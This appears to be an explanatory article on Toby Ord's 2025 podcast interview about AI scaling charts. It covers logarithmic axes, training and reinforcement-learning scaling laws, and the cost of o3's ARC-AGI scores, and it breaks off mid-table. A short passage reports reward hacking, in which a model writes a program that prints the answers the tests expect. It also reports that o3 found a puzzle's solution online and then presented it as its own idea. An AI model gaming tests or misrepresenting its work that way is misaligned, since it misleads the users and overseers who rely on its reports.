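# Toby Ord on AI Scaling Graphs: The 80,000 Hours Podcast Interview of June 2025

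## The interview and how to read a logarithmic axis

*Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand* is episode 219 of *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, the interview show of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work. The host, Rob Wiblin, interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord on 23 May 2025, and the episode came out on 24 June. For nearly three hours, they discuss how AI companies make their models more capable, what that costs, and how the companies' own graphs can mislead people about the cost.

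Ord is a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. His best-known book, *The Precipice* (2020), surveys threats to humanity's future, from asteroids and pandemics to AI, and estimates about a one in ten chance that AI will destroy most of humanity's potential this century.

Wiblin and Ord begin with what had changed since the book. In 2019 the most advanced systems were game players such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which could play only chess, shogi and Go. By 2025 language models could talk about almost anything, and trillion-dollar companies had begun competing to build them. About ten minutes in, Wiblin and Ord turn to the main topic of the interview's first half, the shift from improving models by training bigger ones to improving them by letting them work longer on each question. Ord explains how this shift affects prices, competition and regulation, then discusses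 the risks of the training methods that came with it.

Wiblin turns to the graphs mentioned in the title an hour and 25 minutes into the episode and spends 21 minutes on them, about an eighth of the total. He says he is skipping most of one argument because logarithmic charts are hard to describe to people who are only listening. The last hour or so is about policy, including Ord's case for at least discussing a moratorium on AI beyond human level.

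Listeners can find what they missed in three essays that Forethought, a research organisation where Ord is an affiliate, published early in 2025. *The Scaling Paradox* (13 January) covers graphs of training and is the source of Ord's remark that halving a model's error takes a million times as much computation. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (21 January) examines the results that OpenAI published for two of its models, o1 and o3. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (13 February) discusses the consequences for markets and governments.

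The episode's title is harsher than what Ord says in it. He tells Wiblin that the companies are mostly confused by their own charts, and that he thinks they are trying to deceive in relatively few cases. He had been more suspicious in January, when he ended the log-x essay by suggesting that a company that leaves the useful comparisons off its chart may not want readers to know how well its method scales.

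### Schooling and time on the job

Compute is the amount of processing used to train or run a model. Ord explains it as the number of steps the computers take, leaving memory aside. Researchers often count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The model receives the opening words of a passage and guesses the next one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word slightly more likely. After trillions of words, the model is a "base model", which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training makes it useful as an assistant, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Ord notes that the names are confusing because both stages are part of training.

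Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, rewarding a model for outcomes. They set it maths or programming problems with answers they can check, let it write out long attempts, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more common. They can also grade the steps along the way, as a teacher gives marks for method. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind system, used reinforcement learning to become superhuman at Go by playing against itself.

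Ord has two worries about the method. The first is that the skills systems learn this way have tended to stay narrow. In its early work on about fifty Atari games, DeepMind used one learning procedure but had to train a separate player for each game. The second is that a system rewarded for results may reach them in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that cannot solve a programming problem may write a program that just prints the answers the tests expect.

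Ord thinks OpenAI's own announcement of o3 contains an example of this. The company showed the model solving a visual puzzle, a row of numbers whose missing last entry is R, for a car's reverse gear. Ord noticed in the published working that the model had searched the web for the puzzle's text, which leads to a *Hindustan Times* page with the solution, and had then presented the idea about cars as if it had just come up with it.

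Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer. Inference scaling means improving the answers by using more compute each time the model runs.

To distinguish training from inference, Ord asks listeners to imagine a company that needs a report for a client. Pre-training is like sending an employee through school, university and perhaps graduate school. Inference is the time the employee gets for this particular job. An ordinary language model is like an employee who must dictate the whole report in one go. Given 100 or 1,000 minutes instead of ten, the employee can draft, criticise and rearrange the report, then hand over only the finished version. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 work like this, writing out long working that the user mostly never sees. In terms Ord borrows from psychology, pre-training improves the model's System 1, its quick intuition, while inference scaling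 gives more room to System 2, its slow and methodical thought.

The company can also spend more on the same report by giving the brief to ten employees at once and having an eleventh choose the best result. AI developers do this too, often while also letting the model work longer.

The comparison is a good one, though it makes inference scaling sound easier than it is. A manager can just move a deadline. Ord says developers can't do the same with a model, because each time they want its chain of working to be ten times longer, they have to use a lot of reinforcement learning to keep it coherent. So more time on the job requires some more schooling as well. The larger difference between the two is that a company pays for schooling once but pays for working time on every job.

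### Reading a log-x chart

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with two charts side by side. They plotted the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute in one chart and inference compute in the other. Accuracy appeared to climb at a healthy, steady rate in both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers on them.

Equal steps on an ordinary axis add the same amount (10, 20, 30), while equal steps on a logarithmic axis multiply by the same factor (1, 10, 100). Ord uses "log-x chart" for a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis and an ordinary vertical one. The technical term is "linear-log", and the reverse is "log-linear", but he considers both names useless for communication because nobody remembers which axis comes first.

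An invented example shows what such a chart does. Suppose that a model answers 20% of the questions in a test correctly with one unit of compute and 80% with 100 units, and that its results in between form a straight line on a log-x chart. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps. The model gains 60 points over those two steps, so it gains 30 points per tenfold increase. With *C* for the units of compute:

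accuracy (%) = 20 + 30 × log₁₀ *C*

Here log₁₀ *C* is the number of tenfold steps above one unit, so it is 0 for one unit, 1 for ten and 2 for a hundred. The compute needed at each level is as follows.

| Accuracy | Units of compute | Extra units for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 46.4 | 24.9 |
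| 80% | 100 | 53.6 |

Each gain of ten points multiplies the compute by about 2.15. Going from 70% to 80% takes more additional compute than it took to reach 70%, and about 46 times as much additional compute as going from 20% to 30%. On the log-x chart, those two steps have the same width.

On an ordinary horizontal axis, ten centimetres long and running from 0 to 100 units, the same results form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The 50% point is one centimetre from the left edge. At 50 units, halfway across, the model has reached 71%, and it gains only nine more points over the right half of the chart.

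Most people who have seen a logarithmic chart have seen one with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as the usual chart of Moore's law. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the chart plots transistor counts against evenly spaced years. The version in Ord's Forethought essay covers 1970 to 2020 on a scale from 1,000 transistors to 50 billion. On an ordinary vertical axis ten centimetres high, a chip with five million transistors would be a hundredth of a millimetre above the bottom, and the line would look flat until a steep rise at the end. The logarithmic axis turns this explosive growth into a straight line with a modest slope, which makes the growth look smaller than it was.

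On a log-x chart the squashing is sideways, and it is the cost that shrinks. Turning the formula round makes this plain:

*C* = 10^((accuracy − 20)/30)

Under Moore's law, transistor counts grow exponentially over time. In the invented example, compute grows exponentially as the score rises, and that compute costs money in chips and electricity. Someone used to Moore's law charts will see a straight line on a log-x chart and mistake it for good news. The line makes the returns to spending look better than they are, because each step to the right seems to buy the same improvement for the same money, when it costs ten times as much as the step before.

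Very crude methods also have exponential costs. Ord points to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran language models on the same problems tens, hundreds or thousands of times and kept the best solution. Between about 20% and 80% accuracy, many results from this brute-force method were close to straight lines on log-x charts, much like o1's. A straight line therefore can't show that a model has learned to think better. Ord guessed that o1 did beat brute force, but he based this on how long the model had taken to develop, because he could infer so little from the published data.

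The line cannot stay straight forever, because scores cannot exceed 100%, which the line in the example would reach at about 464 units. Over a wide enough range, results of this kind form an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near a ceiling, which may be well below 100%. Most of the gains occur in the middle stretch, so Ord thinks it fair to summarise the whole curve as logarithmic returns.

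None of this means that progress is slow. A log-x chart like this has no dates on it. It shows how much a higher score costs with a given model. How quickly scores rise over the years also depends on how fast spending grows and how fast the cost of a given result falls. If a company multiplied its compute by ten every year, the model in the example would gain a steady 30 points a year for as long as the company could afford it.

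Falling prices have the same effect without any extra spending. According to the estimates Ord uses from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and compute itself was getting about 1.4 times cheaper. Together, these cut the price of a given result by a factor of roughly four each year. In the example, a budget that buys a score of 20% today would buy 38% in a year, 56% in two and 74% in three. The 80% result, which initially cost a hundred times the budget, would become affordable after a little over three years.

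Those rates are uncertain. Epoch's figure for algorithms comes from training, and Ord does not know whether inference will improve faster or slower. In the interview, Wiblin suggests that prices might be falling much faster, by nearly a factor of ten a year. Ord replies that the tenfold reductions will end at some point, though nobody yet knows when, and possibly while the best results are still too expensive for almost every task.

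## The graphs of training compute: a millionfold increase to halve the error

Ord told Rob Wiblin on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* that halving a model's error takes a million times as much compute. He was drawing on a graph in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020). They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. They took the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, and averaged the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities to get the test loss. A model with a loss of 6 typically gives the right token a chance of about 1 in 400, and one with a loss of 3 gives it about 1 in 20.

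When both axes are logarithmic, loss plotted against compute forms a straight line, which means that the relationship is a power law:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply the compute by 2^(1/0.050), or 2^20, which is 1,048,576.

Ord gets the same answer from the axes of the graph in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). The loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from a ten-millionth of a petaflop-day to a tenth of one (a petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP). Readers can't see this in the slope of the line, because the axes are cropped and stretched so that it runs from corner to corner. Ord also notes that if accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, which he considers an unusually high exponent.

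A small change in the exponent greatly changes the answer. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the law to their raw results, without correcting for inefficient training settings, and got 0.057. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute. They recommend the corrected 0.050 for predictions, so Ord's choice is fair.

Companies saw the same numbers and kept spending. By Ord's figures, training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, roughly 70 times more at each step. According to the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%, yet people who used the models noticed a large improvement each time. Ord argues that companies kept spending because they could still afford far more. A big company could afford even a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the result might be a system that could do more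 than half of all human work. Revenue could also grow much faster than the technical measures, and the revenue from each model could help pay for the next.

The poor returns were hard to notice because spending rose so quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, training compute was growing fourfold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this was equivalent to a twelvefold increase each year, a rate that produces a millionfold increase in about five and a half years.

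### The floor under the loss

Text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure, for example, whether the next word after "she ordered a" will be "coffee" or "beer". Even a perfect model would therefore have some loss, and a law in which loss falls towards zero must eventually fail. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and guessed that the lowest possible loss was near 1.7, though they thought the figure highly uncertain. For GPT-4's compute, about 230,000 petaflop-days, their formula gives a loss of 1.43, which is below their guess. They suggested that how far a model's loss is above the minimum would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in this gap might make a model noticeably better.

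Two years later, a team at DeepMind put the floor into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, then used the results to design a model called Chinchilla, whose name has stuck to the law:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the floor, and the other two terms are the loss that a developer can remove by making the model larger or training it on more text.

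Compute (*C*) is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so on a fixed budget, raising one of *N* and *D* means lowering the other. According to the formula, the best split increases *N* as *C*^0.45 and *D* as *C*^0.55. The term for size then falls as *C*^−(0.45 × 0.34) and the term for data as *C*^−(0.55 × 0.28). Both exponents are about −0.154, so the removable part shrinks at that rate. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.154) times the compute, or about 91 times with the unrounded exponent.

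Later researchers found mistakes in the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the DeepMind team had rounded one exponent too much and that its fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit has a higher floor, 1.82, and falls towards it more steeply.

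| What halves | Fit | Exponent | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | Kaplan and colleagues, corrected | 0.050 | 1,050,000 times |
| The whole loss | Kaplan and colleagues, raw | 0.057 | 190,000 times |
| The part above the floor | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.154 | 91 times |
| The part above the floor | Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.155 | 88 times |
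| The part above the floor | Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 49 times |

Ord draws the opposite lesson from Chinchilla, concluding in the Forethought essay that scaling looks worse than it did in 2020. His reason is that the paper's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line, so each improvement takes even more compute than a power law would predict. He is right about the total loss. The paper's printed formula gives the Chinchilla model a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is above the floor. Using 91 times the compute would bring the total to about 1.81, a drop of 6%, and no amount of compute could halve it.

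But a floor on the error bends the curve this way even when the removable part of the error keeps shrinking at a steady rate. So the bend is weak evidence that models are getting harder to improve, because it may only mean that less error is left to remove.

Neither a million nor 91 measures how much more useful a model becomes. Ord acknowledges at the end of his essay that real-world effects may scale much better than the standard measures do. Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that AI has no scale on which each extra point means the same amount of extra ability, as each extra degree means the same rise in temperature, and that without one an improvement can't be called large or small. If he is right, Ord's million correctly describes the compute needed to reduce loss but is a poor guide to how much the extra spending improved the models.

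### The two o1 charts

The charts that OpenAI published with o1 measure something closer to ability, the share of AIME competition problems that the model solved. Ord compared the two charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October 2025. He reads each unnumbered horizontal axis as covering a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference and from about 33% to 66% with more RL training. The training line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute.

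"Half" is a rounded figure. A gain of 33 points from two tenfold increases in compute is 16.5 points per increase, and at that rate 60 points would take about 4,300 times the compute. Ord checks his rule against a chart from the o3 launch, in which four tenfold increases in RL training, spread over o1 and o3, raise the score on another version of the AIME from about 26% to 88%. At that rate, 60 points would take about 7,400 times the compute. Either figure would support his argument nearly as well as 10,000.

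He then asks how much RL it would take to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Here he uses a rounder figure of about 100 times more pre-training compute per generation. Estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI suggest that matching 100 times the training takes about 1,000 times the inference, which is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take six, or a million times the RL compute.

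This estimate depends more on the unlabelled axes than the first does, because any error in the slopes goes into an exponent. Without rounding, Ord's readings give about 285,000 instead of a million. If the training axis covered a factor of 30 instead of 100, the result would be about 11,000. The o3 chart makes such a large error unlikely, though it comes from the same company and the same kind of test. Ord also points out that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two other benchmarks, which would fit if GPT-5 had ten times the RL training. He doesn't know that it did, so this is little more than a consistency check.

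Poor returns did not matter much while RL was a tiny part of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. At that level, a tenfold increase in RL adds only about a third to the cost of training. Once RL and pre-training are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord guessed that companies had already multiplied RL compute by about a million while at most doubling the cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability after GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended.

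### What RL experiments have found

Published experiments have found the same general shape that Ord describes. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on RL runs and found S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the part of the curve before the ceiling. They trained small language models on chess games, gave them RL on chess puzzles, and found that each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same number of points.

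Khatri and colleagues disagree with Ord about how fixed the slope is. When they used more precise arithmetic in a model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Other changes did not affect the ceiling but let the model reach it with less compute. The slope in OpenAI's 2024 chart therefore depends partly on the methods OpenAI used in 2024.

Shen and colleagues also found that RL improved models more after longer pre-training. The slope grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, and a one-billion-weight model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern. As total compute grew, the best share to use for RL also rose, from 5% to 32% for one of the smallest chess models. Ord's estimate covers only what RL can add to a fixed pre-trained model. A company that improves both pre-training and RL should do better than that, although nobody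 can tell from small chess models how much better.

None of these studies tested a forecast over close to a millionfold increase. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to their early results, then nearly doubled the compute to see which fitted better. The line fitted better in one run and the S-curve in the other. Predictions for mathematics held up, while those for coding and planning were less reliable. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that no single straight-line law holds over the whole of training in Craftax, a survival game, and argues that there is no reason to expect one for every task.

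So Ord's "half the slope" is a reasonable description of two OpenAI charts, and the million is an educated guess, as he says himself.

### The forecasts so far

In the 2025 interview Ord said that the pre-training era had ended, and in October he wrote that pre-training scaling "had stalled". The evidence from that year mostly supports him. Ryan Greenblatt observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (August 2025) that several companies had done training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and that no very large jump had followed. The public evidence for 2026 is thinner, because companies don't publish their training curves and outsiders can't easily separate the effects of pre-training from those of RL. The chess results are a reason not to dismiss pre-training, because if longer pre-training makes RL more effective, it can still be worth doing when its direct effect is hard to notice.

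His forecasts about the pace of progress have held up less well. In February 2026 Ord wrote that he expected a little slowing that year and appreciable slowing from 2027, as RL became expensive. The best-known measure of the pace is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In 2026 METR's data showed horizons on its software tasks growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 110 days. Greenblatt had put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

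Even people who follow the measure closely were surprised. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts were "much too conservative". She did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

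The trend has held up under some checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, even though an individual horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the climb from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the climb from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models already had horizons of about an hour in March 2025, so the growth since then has been on the harder part of the scale, which makes its speed more impressive.

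Two facts make this result less damaging to Ord's view. He anticipated it in the same February discussion, saying that METR's horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, and that a benchmark that ignores cost would barely reflect the expense. METR's graph also plots horizons against dates, so it doesn't measure returns to compute. A proper test of his view would hold the cost of each task fixed.

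The second is that the tasks are the kind RL suits best, with answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's update also included work that takes judgement, and the results there were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful.

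Still, the small slowdown Ord expected in 2026 has not appeared on this measure, and he does not expect the larger one until 2027. That prediction could fail because his graphs cover only how much AI improves with more compute, and better algorithms can make up for poor returns to compute if researchers find them quickly enough. Newsroom America also mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might already be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

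Ord's longer-range forecasts are too wide to test with one year of evidence. In the 2025 interview he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, at about one in four by 2030. In 2026 he argued in *Broad Timelines* that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of dates. His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. These figures are for "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, so they can't be compared directly with his 2025 estimate for AGI.

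He applied the same caution to METR's trend when he returned to Wiblin's show in July 2026, in the episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He said that even if the trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, but thought it more likely to take longer than a decade.

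## OpenAI's o3 chart: a higher score at a far higher cost

The chart that Wiblin singles out in the interview is about the cost of running models, not of training them. It shows scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. People find this easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on a private set of the puzzles. Language models did very badly, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

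OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, had tested an early version, which it now calls o3-preview, on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives it 75.7% in a cheaper test and 87.5% in a test with about 172 times as much compute. The chart placed both results far above o1's, with dollars per puzzle on a logarithmic horizontal axis. A month later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) listed the following figures. (Its o1 scores differ by a few points from those on the chart, which ran from 25% to 32%.)

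| Model and setting | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, low | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3-preview, high | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

On a linear cost axis ten centimetres long and ending at $3,400, all three o1 results would be within a twentieth of a millimetre of the left edge. The cheaper o3-preview result would be a little over half a millimetre from it.

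### 1,024 attempts at each puzzle

o3-preview made six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper test and 1,024 in the expensive one. As Ord explains to 80,000 Hours, the final answer was the one that came up most often. Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both tests. So the model did not think any longer in the expensive test. It just started from scratch another 1,018 times and took a bigger vote.

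In an April Twitter thread, Ord (2025) estimated that the model wrote about 137 pages per attempt and 43 million words per puzzle, compared with 44 million words in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He added that his ten-year-old can solve these puzzles in about four minutes. The *Britannica* comparison is a fair way to convey the waste. But o3-preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, averaging about 42,000 words, the length of a short novel, so Wiblin takes the comparison too far when he praises OpenAI for getting a model to reason about one puzzle for the length of the *Britannica*.

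Nobody outside OpenAI knows what o3's score cost. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by a price per token. Since o3 had no price yet, ARC Prize used another model's. It has now done this three times.

| Date of estimate | Price borrowed from | Price per million tokens | Cheaper test | Expensive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
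| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Ord's "$3,000" and "$30,000" are rounded versions of the first two estimates for the expensive test. The number of tokens was the same across the estimates. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of compute involved. BusinessGhana reposted the story as *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* that the expensive test also disappeared from ARC Prize's leaderboard, because it only shows systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

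Ord treated the March increase as new information about o3. He wrote that people had assured him the price would soon come down, but it had gone up tenfold. He also noted that o3 was barely above the o1 trend on the revised chart, and said he was now less impressed by the step from o1 to o3. But ARC Prize had only changed its guess at o3's price. When it settled on $80 per million tokens, o3-preview's results moved most of the way back to their January positions, which largely removes this reason for being less impressed.

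### Was o3 better than o1?

Ord's main objection, in his log-x essay for Forethought, is that nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. Even the cheaper o3-preview test used 15 times as many tokens as o1 at its highest setting, and the expensive one used about 2,600 times as many. When he connected each model's data points, he thought o3's line looked somewhat better, but the gap between the two models' tests is too wide for this comparison to settle much.

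A fairer comparison would have used a single attempt by o3-preview, which would have cost about $3.30 at January's prices, fairly close to the $1.31 for o1. But ARC Prize's report gives no score for a single attempt.

The second objection is that o3-preview had trained on puzzles of the same kind. Ord and ARC Prize describe this training differently. In the interview, Ord says that the model could train on 80% of the puzzles and was then tested on the remaining 20%. In his April thread, he wrote that it had trained on 75% of the "public test set". According to ARC Prize, OpenAI trained it on 75% of the public *training* set, which contains 400 puzzles meant to show people and programs what the puzzles are like. So o3-preview trained on about 300 puzzles, and ARC Prize tested it on 100 others from a separate collection.

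That is less damning than either of Ord's versions, but his point still holds that students do better on exams after working through similar papers. According to the LessWrong comment *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold*, OpenAI called the puzzles "just a tiny fraction" of o3's training data. But the company published no score for a version that had never seen them, so outsiders can't tell how much the practice helped.

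Ord's third objection is that the o3 OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 scored only about 50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium, and at the high setting the model often failed to return an answer. Ord suspects that practice explains quite a bit of the difference. It may, but ARC Prize also notes that the released o3 was a different model, handled images, used less compute per question, and had been tuned for chat and other products.

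The released version of o3 allowed the comparison at similar cost that Ord wanted. In June, a month after the interview, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported that o3 scored 60.8% at its high setting, for $0.50 per puzzle. o1 had scored 20.5% for $0.43. Price is only a proxy for compute, and the puzzles had been on the internet for years, so o3 had probably been trained on some of them. Still, o3 nearly tripled o1's score for about the same money, so Wiblin's suggestion that it might be no more efficient than o1 now looks wrong.

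### Brute force and votes

*Large Language Monkeys*, the brute-force study that Ord compares with o1, is also useful for judging o3-preview's 1,024 attempts. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of up to 10,000 attempts was right, and called the share of problems solved in this way the coverage. On a set of real software bugs, one open-weight model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. In many of their experiments, coverage *c* after *k* attempts was close to

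*c* = exp(*a* × *k*^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. A curve of this kind through the two software results (with *a* about −1.84 and *b* about −0.21) gives 32% for ten attempts and 50% for a hundred. Each tenfold increase adds 16 or 17 points, which is almost a straight line on a log-x chart.

Coverage only matters if someone can pick out the right attempt. Programmers can run tests on each one, but o3-preview relied on a vote, which selects the model's most common answer and so misses a right answer that is rare. When Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model maths problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Without a way to check answers, they had to choose by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts, and the biggest improvement they got was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

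This makes brute force a poor explanation of o3-preview's score. If the answers were chosen by vote, the right one must have been among the model's most common answers on nearly nine puzzles in ten, and more voting can't produce that result when a model's usual answer is wrong. Chollet argued at the time that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute. But he also noted in his report that programs that simply tried combinations of rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, so real brute force could perhaps have achieved half of the score.

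*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a 2024 system in which Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 wrote small programs, tried them on the example grids and revised the best ones. It scored 53.6% for about $29 per puzzle. o3-preview scored 75.7% at a similar price, $27 per puzzle on the latest estimate, though it had the advantage of training on similar puzzles.

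### What progress would look like

In his essay, Ord says he would like to see a chart that shows the old and new models over an overlapping range of costs, along with lines for brute force and for people. If the new model's line were only shifted to the left, each score would be cheaper by a constant factor. He thinks the finished o1 improved on its preview version in this way, reaching the same scores at about a third of the cost. He doesn't count that as great progress when costs rise exponentially. He would be more impressed if the line rose more steeply, or if it levelled off at 80% where earlier ones had levelled off at 40%.

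Ord's example of a steeper line comes from game-playing programs. With 30 possible moves at each turn, a program that checks every sequence six moves ahead has to examine 30^6, or 729 million. Alpha-beta pruning skips sequences that cannot affect the choice of move, and at best leaves only around 30^3, or 27,000. The number still grows exponentially with depth, but the exponent is half as large, so the slope on a log-x chart doubles. Ord found the same kind of difference in a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks, where the human line was steeper than any model's.

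By this standard, many better models are only modest improvements. Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family had curves with about the same slope, and that a stronger model's curve was further to the left.

ARC Prize has since adopted part of Ord's design. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each reasoning model's results against cost, with a line connecting the results at different levels of effort. The lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

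### A five-year forecast

In January 2025 the expensive test seemed to cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and Ord thought an untrained person would solve one for $3. He expected AI costs to fall about fourfold a year, which would close this thousandfold gap in about five years (4^5 is 1,024). He wrote that OpenAI had given a glimpse of what the same money would buy in 2030. His best guess was that AI would beat 88% at a human price in less than six years. ARC Prize, which had paid people about $5 per puzzle, expected the model's abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". By May Ord sounded closer to that view, telling Wiblin that the result showed what might be possible "maybe a year or more into the future".

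The cost per puzzle fell below what a person would charge about 13 months after the essay. On 11 December 2025 ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5%, a 390-fold improvement in efficiency in a year, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves SOTA on ARC-AGI with 390X Efficiency Boost* (2025). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, gives the cost as $11.64 per puzzle, still more than a person would charge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which AI Stats dates to 19 February 2026, then reportedly scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle.

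The table compares these results with o3-preview's, using ARC Prize's latest prices. It also includes Gemini 3 Pro, which matched o3-preview's result in its cheaper test in November 2025, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

| o3-preview, December 2024 | Later model | Months | Actual fall in cost | Fall at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
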